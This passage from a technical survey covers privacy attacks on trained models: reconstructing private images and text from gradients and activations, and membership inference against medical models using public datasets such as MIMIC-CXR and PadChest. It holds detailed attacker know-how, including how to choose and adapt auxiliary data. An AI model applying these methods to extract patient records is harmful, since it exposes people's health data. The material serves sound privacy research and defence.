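Let *s*(*x*) be the signal that the model would produce for a record *x*, and let *s*₀ be the signal that the attacker observed. One approach is to guess a record, compute its signal, and adjust the guess until the two signals agree:

*x̂* = argmin over *x* of [ *D*(*s*(*x*), *s*₀) + λ *R*(*x*) ]

*D* measures how far apart the signals are, and *R*, weighted by λ, penalises implausible records. Without auxiliary data, *R* can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, because real images are mostly smooth. With auxiliary data, the attacker can train a model to score how realistic an image looks, or train a generator and search over its random inputs, as in the face attacks.

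The other approach is learned inversion, which trains a network *h* to turn the signals of auxiliary records *x*ⱼ back into the records by minimising

Σⱼ ‖ *h*(*s*(*x*ⱼ)) − *x*ⱼ ‖²

The attacker's guess at the private record is then *h*(*s*₀).

A search compares every guess with the observed gradients or activations, so it needs auxiliary data only to choose between guesses that fit about equally well. A trained inverter doesn't check its output this way and depends entirely on what it learned from the auxiliary records. However, the attacker can easily adapt it to defences. If the participants add noise to their gradients, the attacker adds the same kind of noise to the inverter's training examples.

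### Learned inversion of gradients

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, tested learned inversion on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 15,000 weights. The server knew the weights and the defence, and had 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It tried to recover other CIFAR-10 images from their gradients. These are the MSEs when each gradient came from a single image (lower is better):

| Attack | No defence | Only the sign of each value | Only the largest 1% of values | Added noise |
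|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without auxiliary data | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Search with a generator | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| Learned inversion | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |

The generator-based search also used matched auxiliary data and performed best when there was no defence. With a defence, learned inversion was much better. Part of its advantage may be that a trained inverter does not need *D*, which is hard to choose well for a damaged gradient.

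Wu and colleagues then tested smaller auxiliary sets. The inverter did nearly as well with 5,000 images as with 50,000. When the participants used a defence, it still beat both searches with only 500 images. Without a defence, it lost to the generator-based search even with all 50,000.

To test the match, they trained the target on five of the ten classes and gave the attacker a mixture of images from both halves. When only 1% of the mixture, or 250 images, came from the target's classes, the inverter's MSE with sign-only gradients was at most 0.02. A single colluding participant might be able to supply that many images. With none from the target's classes, the error was very high, even without a defence. One possible reason is that an image's label strongly affects the last layer's gradient, so the inverter had not been trained on gradients like the ones it had to decode.

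Synthetic images largely solved this problem. Wu and colleagues split the unmatched images into frequency components (from broad shading to fine detail), measured the mean and variance of each, and drew random images with the same statistics. Adding these to the auxiliary set gave an MSE of 0.015 without a defence and between 0.029 and 0.045 with one. The random images contain no recognisable objects, so the inverter cannot have learned from them what the missing classes look like. They probably helped by giving it a wider range of gradients to learn from. Random images built from pixel statistics instead gave a higher MSE of 0.045 without a defence, so image-like statistics still mattered.

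The results for text are stranger. One model judged whether sentences from CoLA, a linguistics dataset, were grammatical. Another learned to predict the next word in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The attacker had either real text from the same dataset or nonsense made by drawing each word at random according to how often it occurs. The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered in the right position:

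| Private text | Auxiliary text | No defence | Signs only | Largest 1% | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Real sentences | 61.9 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| CoLA | Random words | 52.0 | 50.8 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| WikiText | Real text | 89.6 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
| WikiText | Random words | 91.1 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 |

Training the inverter on real sentences worked better for CoLA, but training it on random words worked better for WikiText. The difference may come from the task the attacked model was trained on. In WikiText the model predicts every next word, so its gradient depends directly on each word, whereas in CoLA each sentence has a single yes-or-no label for grammar. When the gradient identifies each word, an inverter trained on real text may learn to guess words from context instead of decoding them from the gradient, while one trained on random words has no context to use.

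All of these tests used gradients from one to four images or a single piece of text. Hospitals would normally average gradients over more records. The server would probably also have to retrain the inverter as the shared model changed, although each training run on images took only about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

### A smaller auxiliary set for the search

Generator-based searches usually assume that the server has an enormous amount of matched data. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object in *GI-PIP* that earlier attacks trained their generators on a whole training set, although federated learning is designed so that no single party holds one. They argue that a server could plausibly have about as much data as a validation set contains, since it might need one to check the shared model.

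GI-PIP replaces the generator with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The attacker trains it on the auxiliary images, so it rebuilds similar images well and noisy ones badly. The search then uses

*R*(*x*) = ‖ *A*(*x*) − *x* ‖²

where *A*(*x*) is the rebuilt image, along with the usual smoothness penalty. *D* is one minus the cosine similarity of the two gradients. An autoencoder has an easier task than a generator because it only has to recognise noise, and does not have to produce realistic images from random numbers.

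Sun and colleagues gave both attacks the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images or the ImageNet validation set, and assumed that the server knew the private images' labels. They measured PSNR in decibels (higher is better):

| Private images | Images per gradient | Search without auxiliary data | Search with a generator | GI-PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
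| ImageNet | 1 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 15.5 |

On ImageNet, the poorly trained generator did not help, and for single images it was worse than having no auxiliary data. It outperformed GI-PIP only when the attacker had more than 70% of ImageNet, or over 900,000 images. GI-PIP needed 3.8%, which is still about 50,000 images.

Sun and colleagues also trained both attacks on five kinds of animal from CIFAR-10, then tested them on different sets of private images. GI-PIP scored 18.6 on new images of the same animals, 16.9 on Persian cats from ImageNet, and 13.1 on trucks. The generator-based search fell further, from 16.4 to 13.3 and then 9.4. Some of the drop on trucks may be because trucks are harder to reconstruct than animals, rather than because they differ from the auxiliary data. There is no score for a search without auxiliary data on the same trucks to check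 this.

Relying too heavily on the autoencoder can remove real content. In one example, the private image showed a dog near a cage. A moderate weight on *R* produced a clear dog, but a very high weight filled the picture with cage texture and the dog disappeared.

### Repairing a bad reconstruction

*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) combines search with a trained network. The attacker first runs an existing gradient inversion attack on public images, which gives pairs of bad reconstructions and originals. The attacker uses these pairs to train a diffusion model (a network that removes noise in steps) to turn each reconstruction into its original. The trained model then repairs reconstructions of private images.

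This repair takes a lot of data. For faces, Carletti and colleagues collected about 107,000 pairs from people in the VGGFace2 dataset who were not among the private faces. Each model update came from 16 images and five rounds of local training. The main measure was DreamSim, a distance that tracks human judgements of similarity (lower is better). The repair cut this distance by 46%, from 0.56 to 0.30.

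The repair kept most of its benefit when the private faces came from FFHQ instead, cutting DreamSim by 32%, from 0.54 to 0.37. The original attack did about equally well on both datasets, so the gain was probably smaller because the repair network's training images matched the FFHQ faces less closely. DreamSim does not measure whether a face is recognisable, so a repaired image might look more realistic without identifying the right person.

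GUIDE also improved attacks on much larger batches. For gradients from 256 ImageNet images, it cut DreamSim from 0.60 to 0.44, though it did slightly worse on another perceptual measure. The attacker collected about 106,000 pairs from the ImageNet validation set, but some pairs came from different stages of the same reconstruction, so there were fewer distinct images than pairs.

### When the attacker doesn't know the client's layers

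In split learning, the server may not know the layers that the hospital runs. It then cannot pass public X-rays through them to make training examples. FORA, the attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), solves this by building a substitute for the hospital's part of the network:

1. During joint training, the server passes auxiliary images through the substitute and compares its activations with those the hospital sends.
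2. It trains a discriminator to tell the two sets of activations apart, and trains the substitute to fool it. A further loss term pulls the two distributions together.
3. After training, the server teaches an inverter to recover auxiliary images from the substitute's activations, then applies it to the hospital's activations.

The private data was either 50,000 CIFAR-10 images or about 163,000 CelebA faces. The server had 5,000 CINIC-10 images (excluding any also in CIFAR-10) or 10,000 FFHQ faces. Halving these sets made almost no difference. With a fifth of them (1,000 CINIC-10 images or 2,000 FFHQ faces), the reconstructions were slightly worse but kept their outlines and most details. At this scale, the public chest X-ray datasets would be large enough.

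Missing classes mattered more. At the second of the four split points tested, PSNR was 22.2 when the auxiliary data covered all ten classes, 20.4 without animals and 18.4 without vehicles. FORA could still reconstruct objects from the missing classes because its inverter learns how activations encode an image, which does not require recognising what the image shows.

The source of the auxiliary images mattered much more for faces than for objects. Using auxiliary images from the same dataset as the target raised PSNR only from 22.2 to 22.8 for CIFAR-10. For CelebA, it raised PSNR from 17.1 to 21.6 and SSIM from 0.476 to 0.777. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that face datasets are more sensitive to how the images were collected and aligned. FORA's training method probably increases this sensitivity. If FFHQ faces are framed differently from CelebA faces, even a perfect copy of the client's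 layers would produce different activations for the two sets. Training penalises that difference, so it pushes the substitute away from a perfect copy.

The choice of attack method can matter more than access to better auxiliary data. With public data alone, FORA reached an SSIM of 0.830 on CIFAR-10 and 0.476 on CelebA. PCAT, an earlier attack, scored 0.642 and 0.316 at the same split, even though it used 5% of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the private CelebA faces.

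FORA did much worse when the hospital ran more of the network. On CIFAR-10, its SSIM fell from 0.926 at the first split to 0.830, 0.622 and then 0.030 at the last split, where both FORA and PCAT failed.

### What 100 images can recover

*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) considers a client that sends activations to a server to get a prediction rather than to train a model. To save bandwidth, the client sends only the largest 5% of its activations, which is 409 of 8,192 values for small photographs from the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset. Hoefler and colleagues also removed the values and gave the attacker only their positions.

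A search without auxiliary data scored an SSIM of 0.059 on these positions, and an inverter trained on 100 images scored 0.173. The difference overstates what 100 images achieve, because an attacker who ignored the signal and always submitted the average image would score 0.145. An inverter trained on 100,000 images scored 0.414, which is about ten times as large an improvement over the average image as 100 images gave.

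The search did badly here partly because a guess is hard to compare with a list of positions. When the client sent all its activations with their values, the search scored 0.436 without auxiliary data, and a fully trained inverter scored 0.559.

Hoefler and colleagues also tested whether an inverter works on classes missing from its training data. It scored 0.405 on new images from the classes it had trained on and 0.423 on images from other classes. There is no sign that the mismatch hurt, though the other classes may have been easier. Dataset size and class mismatch were tested in separate experiments, so the results don't establish that 100 images from the wrong classes would be enough.

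The positions alone can also identify people. Hoefler and colleagues reconstructed the faces of 211 people and used a face-recognition system to match each reconstruction to another photo of the same person. The system ranked the right person first 24.5% of the time when the inverter's training data could include other photos of these people and 20.8% when it could not, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

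### Depth and the pull of the auxiliary data

In the tests so far, the signals still contained a lot of the image. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* examines what happens as later layers discard it. A classifier eventually gives similar activations to all images in a class, which leaves less to distinguish one image from another. The paper expresses this as a lower limit on *H*(*X*|*Z*), the uncertainty about an image *X* that remains after the attacker sees its activations *Z*. Apart from a correction for rounding, the limit is

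*H*(*X*|*Z*) ≥ *H*(*X*) − (*D*/2) ln(2π*e* *R*² / *D*) − ln *K*

Here *H*(*X*) is the initial uncertainty about *X*, *D* is the number of activations, *K* is the number of classes, and *R*² is the mean squared distance of activations from their class average in the most spread-out class. Halving *R*² raises the limit by half a bit per activation.

Accurate reconstruction depends less on the number of layers than on whether this clustering has happened. In a 152-layer residual network, which carries earlier features forward through shortcuts, reconstruction was still accurate after block 48 of 51. In a six-layer vision transformer, which keeps separate features for each patch of the image, it was accurate even from the last layer.

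In the residual network, the inverter also depends more on its training images at later blocks, even when they match. The attacker trained it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. At block 40, its MSE was 0.012 on these images and 0.018 on new ones, about one and a half times as high. At block 50, the figures were 0.021 and 0.057, so the error on new images was more than two and a half times as high.

A test on handwriting shows the effect of a poor match. The target model recognised 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters from Kuzushiji-49. The attacker's auxiliary data was either more of the same characters, digits from MNIST, or Latin letters from EMNIST. All three gave accurate reconstructions in the earlier layers, but from about block 43 the reconstructions drifted towards the auxiliary data. The inverter trained on digits tended to produce shapes like "0", and the one trained on letters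 produced shapes like "D". Matched characters gave the best results overall. EMNIST did better than MNIST when the attacker used the full EMNIST set, but worse when both sets were the same size, so a larger set can partly make up for a poorer match.

### Recovering text from a language model's activations

For text, the auxiliary data can be quite different from the private data. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) studies computers that fine-tune a language model together, each running one stage of a few consecutive layers. The attacker runs the third of six stages and sees the activations from the second.

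The attacker doesn't know the current weights of the earlier layers, but the owner started from a public model. Dai and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the activations of early layers, so the public model is a good substitute. They passed WikiText through it, recorded the activations, and used the pairs of text and activations as shadow data to train an inverter that outputs text.

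The private text came from arXiv papers, web pages, a mixed collection called the Pile, and randomly generated personal details. Across three models, recovery was high on all four, as measured by ROUGE-1 (the overlap in individual words) and BLEU-4 (the overlap in sequences of up to four words), where 1 is perfect:

| Private text | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.96–0.98 | 0.89–0.90 |
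| Web pages | 0.93–0.95 | 0.77–0.80 |
| arXiv papers | 0.88–0.92 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Personal details | 0.80–0.84 | 0.47–0.59 |

The attack recovered 42% to 62% of email addresses and 16% to 42% of phone numbers exactly. (The paper's introduction gives 62% of emails for GPT2-XL, but its detailed results give 55% for that model and 62% for Bloom-7B1.) It correctly recovered at least 95% of birthdays, but no more than 22% of Bitcoin addresses. Wikipedia contains many dates, while a Bitcoin address is a long random string, so the attack must recover every character from the activations.

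The inverter's design mattered more than the text. Dai and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the inverter is choosing between, so 1 is best. When they attacked LLaMA3-8B with an inverter of the same design, perplexity was 1.9 on WikiText and 2 to 13 on the private text. With an inverter based on a different model, Mistral, it was 2.6 on WikiText but 135 to 2,016 on the private text. An attacker who tested the Mistral inverter only on WikiText might not notice how poorly it worked on private text.

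### Does lost information explain the need for a match?

The main results on size and match are below. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Attack and signal | Auxiliary data compared | Measure | More or closer data | Less or more distant data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning To Invert*, signs of the gradient | 250 matched images among 25,000, or no matched images plus synthetic ones | MSE (lower is better) | At most 0.02 | 0.036 |
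| GI-PIP, gradient | Animals to recover animals, or animals to recover trucks | PSNR | 18.6 | 13.1 |
| GUIDE, model update | About 107,000 pairs from the victims' face dataset or a different one | Cut in DreamSim | 46% | 32% |
| FORA, second split, objects | 5,000 images from the same source or a different one | PSNR | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| FORA, second split, objects | 5,000 images with all classes or without vehicles | PSNR | 22.2 | 18.4 |
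| FORA, second split, faces | 10,000 faces from the same source or a different one | PSNR | 21.6 | 17.1 |
| Sparse activations, positions only | 100,000 images or 100 | SSIM | 0.414 | 0.173 |
| Sparse activations, positions only | The same classes or different ones | SSIM | 0.405 | 0.423 |
| Handwriting, earlier layers | The same script or different characters | Visual check | Accurate | Accurate |
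| Handwriting, from about block 43 | The same script or different characters | Visual check | Best of the three | Drifts towards "0" or "D" |
| Language-model activations | WikiText to recover four other kinds of text | ROUGE-1 | Not tested | 0.80–0.98 |

A simple explanation is that the match matters more when the signal has lost more information. Suppose the brightness of a pixel in the hospital's X-rays follows a bell curve with mean *m* and variance τ². The attacker's public X-rays have the same variance but a different mean, *m*′. If the signal reveals the brightness as *b*, with added noise of variance σ², the attacker's best guess is

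(τ² *b* + σ² *m*′) / (τ² + σ²)

On average, this guess is off by σ² / (τ² + σ²) times the difference between *m*′ and *m*. If the noise variance σ² is a ninth of τ², the error is 10% of that difference. If σ² is nine times τ², the error is 90% of it, and the attacker mostly recovers an average public X-ray.

The handwriting results fit this well, since the same three auxiliary sets all worked in earlier layers but produced different shapes in later ones. The CoLA results fit too. Real sentences beat random words by 10 percentage points without a defence and by 13 to 20 with one. GI-PIP supports the related idea that auxiliary data helps more when the signal is worse. Its lead over the search without auxiliary data grew from 2.6 to 3.6 decibels on CIFAR-10 when each gradient averaged eight images instead of one.

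In the image tests in *Learning To Invert*, replacing matched data with unmatched and synthetic images raised the MSE by 0.011 without a defence and by 0.016 to 0.022 with one. But the proportional increase was larger without a defence, where the error rose to nearly four times its level with matched data, compared with 1.6 to 2.6 times with a defence. The comparison is imperfect because the matched and unmatched tests used different sets of private images.

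Several results do not fit. Unmatched images alone failed against undefended gradients, which had lost little information. Random words beat real text on WikiText, and their lead grew when participants used a defence. FORA lost far more from a change of source on faces than on objects at the same split, and even at the first split its SSIM on faces was only 0.485. Hoefler and colleagues' inverter lost nothing on new classes, although the client had discarded 95% of the activations and all of the values. (The new classes were still everyday photographs, so the mismatch may have been small.)

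Most of these exceptions make sense if auxiliary data can be used both to fill in missing information and to learn how the signal encodes the input. The pixel example assumes that the attacker already knows the encoding and needs auxiliary data only to fill in what is missing. A learned inverter also has to learn the encoding from examples. To teach it the encoding, the examples need to cover the signals it will receive, but they don't have to look like the private data. Random words and synthetic images can therefore be good training data, while realistic images with the wrong labels can be bad. FORA needs auxiliary data that is closer to the private data because it also has to infer the hospital's layers.

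If gradients are too noisy, even closely matched public images won't help recover the input. Carletti and colleagues tested GUIDE on noisy gradients from eight ImageNet images. With a little noise, the repair still lowered DreamSim from 0.73 to 0.61. With ten times as much, DreamSim fell only from 0.87 to 0.84 and PSNR got slightly worse. The original attack no longer produced anything recognisable to repair, so better public images could only have made the result look more realistic.

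## Public medical datasets as stand-ins for a hospital's records

Several very large medical research datasets already exist, so an attacker who wants chest X-rays or patient records doesn't have to collect them. Some are open to anyone, while others require a vetted application. These datasets may or may not resemble a particular hospital's records closely enough to stand in for them.

### Who can get the data

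| Dataset | Contents | Access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH | Open download | No signed agreement |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | Open download | No signed agreement |
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays from Stanford | Registration | Research use |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital | Credentials and a signed agreement | No re-identification, no sharing |
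| MIMIC-IV | Records of 364,627 patients at the same hospital | Credentials and a signed agreement | No re-identification, no sharing |
| UK Biobank | Health data on 500,000 volunteers | Approved application | Signed agreement, analysis on UK Biobank's own platform |

Anyone can download the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) from PhysioNet, a website for medical research data. PhysioNet also hosts the two Boston datasets, under stricter terms. The X-rays in *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) are free to researchers who take a course on research with human data, obtain credentials and sign an agreement. The hospital's electronic records in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) are also restricted to credentialed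 users.

Users who sign the PhysioNet agreement promise not to share their access and not to try to identify any person or institution in the data. These promises protect the patients in the dataset. The ban on identification would not cover someone who trains shadow models on MIMIC-CXR to attack a different hospital's model, because that person isn't identifying anyone in MIMIC-CXR. A limit on purpose is more relevant, such as the one in BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement*, which covers the Spanish X-rays in PadChest and permits only research use unless BIMCV approves something else. But a provider cannot easily see what a user does with downloaded images.

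In *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), PhysioNet announced that it would block access to certain controlled-access datasets for users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, to comply with a new US Department of Justice rule. The block applies to internet addresses and affiliations in those countries, so it makes access harder for a researcher at a Russian university but does not stop an attacker with credentials elsewhere.

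### The breach at UK Biobank

UK Biobank has the strictest conditions in the table, but people still took data out of it. In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff then found two more listings. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's findings in June. In two of the three cases, a person who was not registered on the approved project had used a registered researcher's account. All three listings offered tables of de-identified records. Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

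The platform let researchers download their results without any check for participants' records. Older copies are also a risk, because until mid-2024 approved researchers could download much of the data to their own computers. The committee recommended removing these copies as far as possible. In March 2026, UK Biobank responded to a report in *The Guardian* about researchers who unintentionally put participant data online with their code.

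According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, the listed data could include sex, age, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples. Such data would help someone attack a model trained on health records, but not one trained on X-rays.

UK Biobank closed the platform after the breach. On 22 October its chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote that an outside security company had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for official permission to reopen it in phases (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). UK Biobank also stopped accepting applications for new projects and aimed to resume in late 2026.

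Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that vetting researchers beforehand is not enough, because it does little to control where the data goes afterwards. Threat models therefore need to include attackers who could never pass the vetting, since they may still get the data from someone who did, or through that person's account.

### How another hospital's data falls short

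Another hospital's X-rays may be easy to get but a poor match for the target hospital's. Dack and Dai's network could nearly always identify the dataset an X-ray came from, and Rafferty and Rajan's PadChest model had an AUC of only 0.646 on CheXpert.

Some pairs of hospitals match better. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on half of MIMIC-CXR's patients, and it scored 0.851 on 668 Stanford X-rays with labels that experts had checked. The comparison with PadChest is rough because the test images and diagnoses differed, but the labels may explain part of the gap. For both MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert, software extracts the same 14 labels from radiologists' reports, in the same format.

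Labels matter to a membership attack because it usually scores a record by the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis. If two hospitals use different criteria for pneumonia, a shadow model trained on one hospital's data poorly approximates the other hospital's model, even on the same image. An attacker should therefore look for a dataset that has similar patients and uses the target's labelling scheme.

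Resampling can correct some differences between a public dataset and a hospital's records. If the dataset has too many healthy or young patients, the attacker can leave some out, provided the hospital has published its own patient mix. The attacker can also shrink and crop the images as the hospital did. Neither step can reproduce the effects of the hospital's scanners or add patients missing from the dataset. MIMIC-CXR covers only people who had a chest X-ray in one Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2016. MIMIC-IV contains emergency and intensive-care patients but no newborns, so an attacker targeting a neonatal unit's model would find no similar patients in it.

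De-identification creates another mismatch. X-ray machines often write text into the image. In MIMIC-CXR, black boxes cover any of this text that might identify a patient, and underscores replace identifying details in the written reports. A hospital training a model for its own use may do neither. Shadow models trained on MIMIC-CXR would then learn from black boxes and underscores that were absent from the target model's training data.

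### The *Nature* audit

Knolle and colleagues' main purpose was to measure how exposed individual patients are when an attacker's data matches well. Their audit, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers seven datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
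| EMBED | 480,323 mammograms | 23,253 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 30,000 images of the retina | 30,000 | Eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Type of skin condition |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models, for a total of 1,400, not counting those trained for further tests of model size and differential privacy. Each model trained on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given patient's records and about 100 had not. Splitting by patient matters because people often contribute several similar images. When the researchers split by image instead, a patient's other images could remain in the training set, and the test underestimated the risk.

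They then fitted LiRA's two bell curves to each record and computed an AUC from them, which is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records.

When the researchers pooled all records in the usual way, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of patients whose individual scores were high, some close to 1. Knolle and colleagues report that the usual measure of success at a very low false-positive rate did not reveal this group either.

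Taking each patient's highest score exaggerates the risk a little. With 100 models on each side, the AUC estimate for a record that leaks nothing has a standard error of about 0.04. The highest of 20 such estimates would average about 0.58 if their errors were independent, still far from 1.

The shared pool of patients could cause a larger error. Each training set contained half of the pool, and Jälkö and colleagues showed that this makes models look more alike than they should. If all the variation between models came from the choice of patients, a measured AUC of 0.99 would correspond to a true value of about 0.95, and a measured 0.95 to about 0.88. The most exposed patients would still be very exposed, but fewer patients would pass any fixed cut-off.

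Some patients were exposed even when the attacker had only part of their record. In the emergency data, some still had high scores when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. In the heart data, some did when the attacker had only one of the electrocardiogram's 12 signals. Training with differential privacy lowered the scores. But at the strictest setting, some patients' scores still exceeded the limit implied by the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee protected each record separately and these patients had contributed several.

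### Larger models and larger images

Knolle and colleagues report that the number of highly exposed patients rises sharply with model size. Their clearest results come from the skin images, where they counted each image as a separate patient:

| Network | Image size in pixels | Share with an AUC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | 0 |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
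| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The two vision transformers have the same design and differ in the size of their images, so model size alone does not explain the last and largest jump. Larger images contain more detail that a model can memorise, which is worrying because hospitals often use images much larger than 128 pixels across. The early steps in the table are uncertain because 1 in 10,000 of 16,523 images is only one or two images.

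The researchers trained every network with settings chosen for the smallest one, so the larger networks may have overfitted more than they would have with proper tuning. Even so, the larger networks were much more accurate at diagnosing the skin images. On CheXpert, the number of exposed patients also rose with model size, but from a lower level. The vision transformers there posed more risk than the residual networks and were less accurate.

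### Which patients were most exposed

To find out who was most at risk, Knolle and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 1% of records in each of four datasets with the full dataset. In the emergency data, records from patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in the top 1% than expected. Records from Black patients were 31% more common, and records from patients with cancer were 18% more common.

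The differences were much larger in the mammograms. Images with findings that might be cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, and images of extremely dense breasts about 8.5 times as often. The models were trained to predict breast density, without tumour labels. An image can therefore stand out in training even if its unusual feature is unrelated to the model's task.

Most of the heavily overrepresented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, but group size was only weakly to moderately related to exposure. Some comparisons also mix several causes. For example, breast density probably accounts for part of the difference between racial groups in the mammograms.

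### Why the auditor's data differs from an outsider's

In all of these patient-level tests, the shadow models were trained on different random halves of the same patients as the target, with the same scanners, labels and preprocessing. This is the right choice for an audit, because a hospital has its own data and wants to know what a well-equipped attacker could do. It also needs to compare models trained with and without the same patient, and matched data keeps other differences from affecting the result.

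The audit computes a patient's score by ranking many models by their confidence on that patient's record. An outsider has only one model and must decide whether its confidence is high enough to suggest that the record was in the training data, which requires knowing where the two bell curves lie.

Suppose the hospital's model would give an unusual X-ray an average LiRA-style score of 6 if it had trained on it and 2 if it had not, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC for that X-ray is 0.998. An auditor who knows both score distributions sets the threshold at 4 and wrongly flags a non-member about 2% of the time. The outsider's shadow models, trained on another hospital's X-rays, give average scores of 5 with the X-ray and −1 without it. The outsider therefore sets the threshold at 2 and would wrongly flag the patient half the time if they were a non-member. The AUC is correct, but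 the outsider cannot use the separation it measures because their threshold is based on another hospital's data.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all of their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics card. In the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georgios Kaissis, one of the researchers, says an attacker needs access to the model, the record in question, and models built on the same type of data. Another hospital's X-rays are the same type of data, but the patient-level audit does not test whether they are similar enough to stand in for the target hospital's.

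Kaissis suggests that the attacker might have stolen the record in a cyberattack. If the record came from the hospital that trained the model, the attacker already knows that the person was a patient there. The attacker then learns something new from membership only if the model was trained on a narrower group, such as patients with one disease.

### One attack across hospitals

Knolle and colleagues tried one attack with another hospital's data. Their targets were two chest X-ray classifiers from TorchXRayVision, an open-source library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Their only shadow model was a classifier from the same library trained on PadChest. They attacked both targets with RMIA, which compares each record with others to correct for a difference in overall confidence. The comparison records were 500 images chosen at random from the test itself.

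The test set had 25,000 images from CheXpert (Stanford) and 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR (Boston). For each model, the members were the images from the dataset it was trained on, and the non-members were the images from the other dataset. The attack's AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

These scores are hard to interpret because every member came from one hospital and every non-member from the other. The language-model tests that used older text for members and newer text for non-members had the same flaw. Dack and Dai's network could have separated most of these images without using either target model.

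The reversed test rules out the possibility that the scores reflected only the PadChest model's lower confidence on one hospital's images. If they had, the attack would have given higher scores to the same hospital's images both times, and one AUC would have been below 0.5. Both were above it, so the scores must have depended partly on the target models. But a model trained on Stanford X-rays may be more confident about any Stanford X-ray, including those of patients who weren't in its training data, so the attack could have detected which hospital an X-ray came from instead of membership.

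The audit's other results make this more likely. LiRA, with 190 matched shadow models, did little better than guessing on pooled records, so a single mismatched model is unlikely to have found more real members. However, the attacks targeted different models, and the library's model may leak more.

Knolle and colleagues warn that the scores are not comparable with those from the usual test, but argue that members and non-members can be expected to differ in a real attack. Whether they do depends on what the attacker wants to know. The difference would help an attacker learn which hospital a stranger's X-ray came from, though the attacker could also learn this from the image alone. But to learn whether a known patient of the Stanford hospital was in the training set, the attacker has to tell Stanford patients apart, and the test does not measure that.

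A better test would take members and non-members from the same hospital and shadow models from another. The audit already produced most of what this test needs, since it trained 200 models on CheXpert and 200 on MIMIC-CXR, with the same labels and image size. The MIMIC-CXR models could be used to set a threshold for each CheXpert patient, and the CheXpert models to measure how often that threshold identifies membership correctly.

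The attack showed that an outsider may not need any public images to build a shadow model. The PadChest classifier was ready to download and can be queried on an ordinary computer. BIMCV encourages people who train models on PadChest to share the weights. The providers of MIMIC-IV instead ask users to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement as the data.

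### Rare patients and thin coverage

The most exposed patients tend to be unusual, and some of them have few counterparts in public datasets. Whether this scarcity protects them depends on where they are rare.

Some patients are rare in the target's training set but common in other datasets. A model trained at a hospital with few Black or Medicaid patients may expose those patients more, but another hospital's public dataset may include thousands of similar people. Likewise, an imaging view that is uncommon at one hospital may be routine at another. An outsider could then have more examples of such cases than the hospital itself.

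Public data probably has the worst coverage of people with rare diseases or very unusual histories. Patients with a rare disease are scarce everywhere, and de-identification can also remove the details that make a person unusual. For example, UK Biobank withholds rare occupations and free-text notes from researchers, and MIMIC-IV records the age of everyone over 89 as 91.

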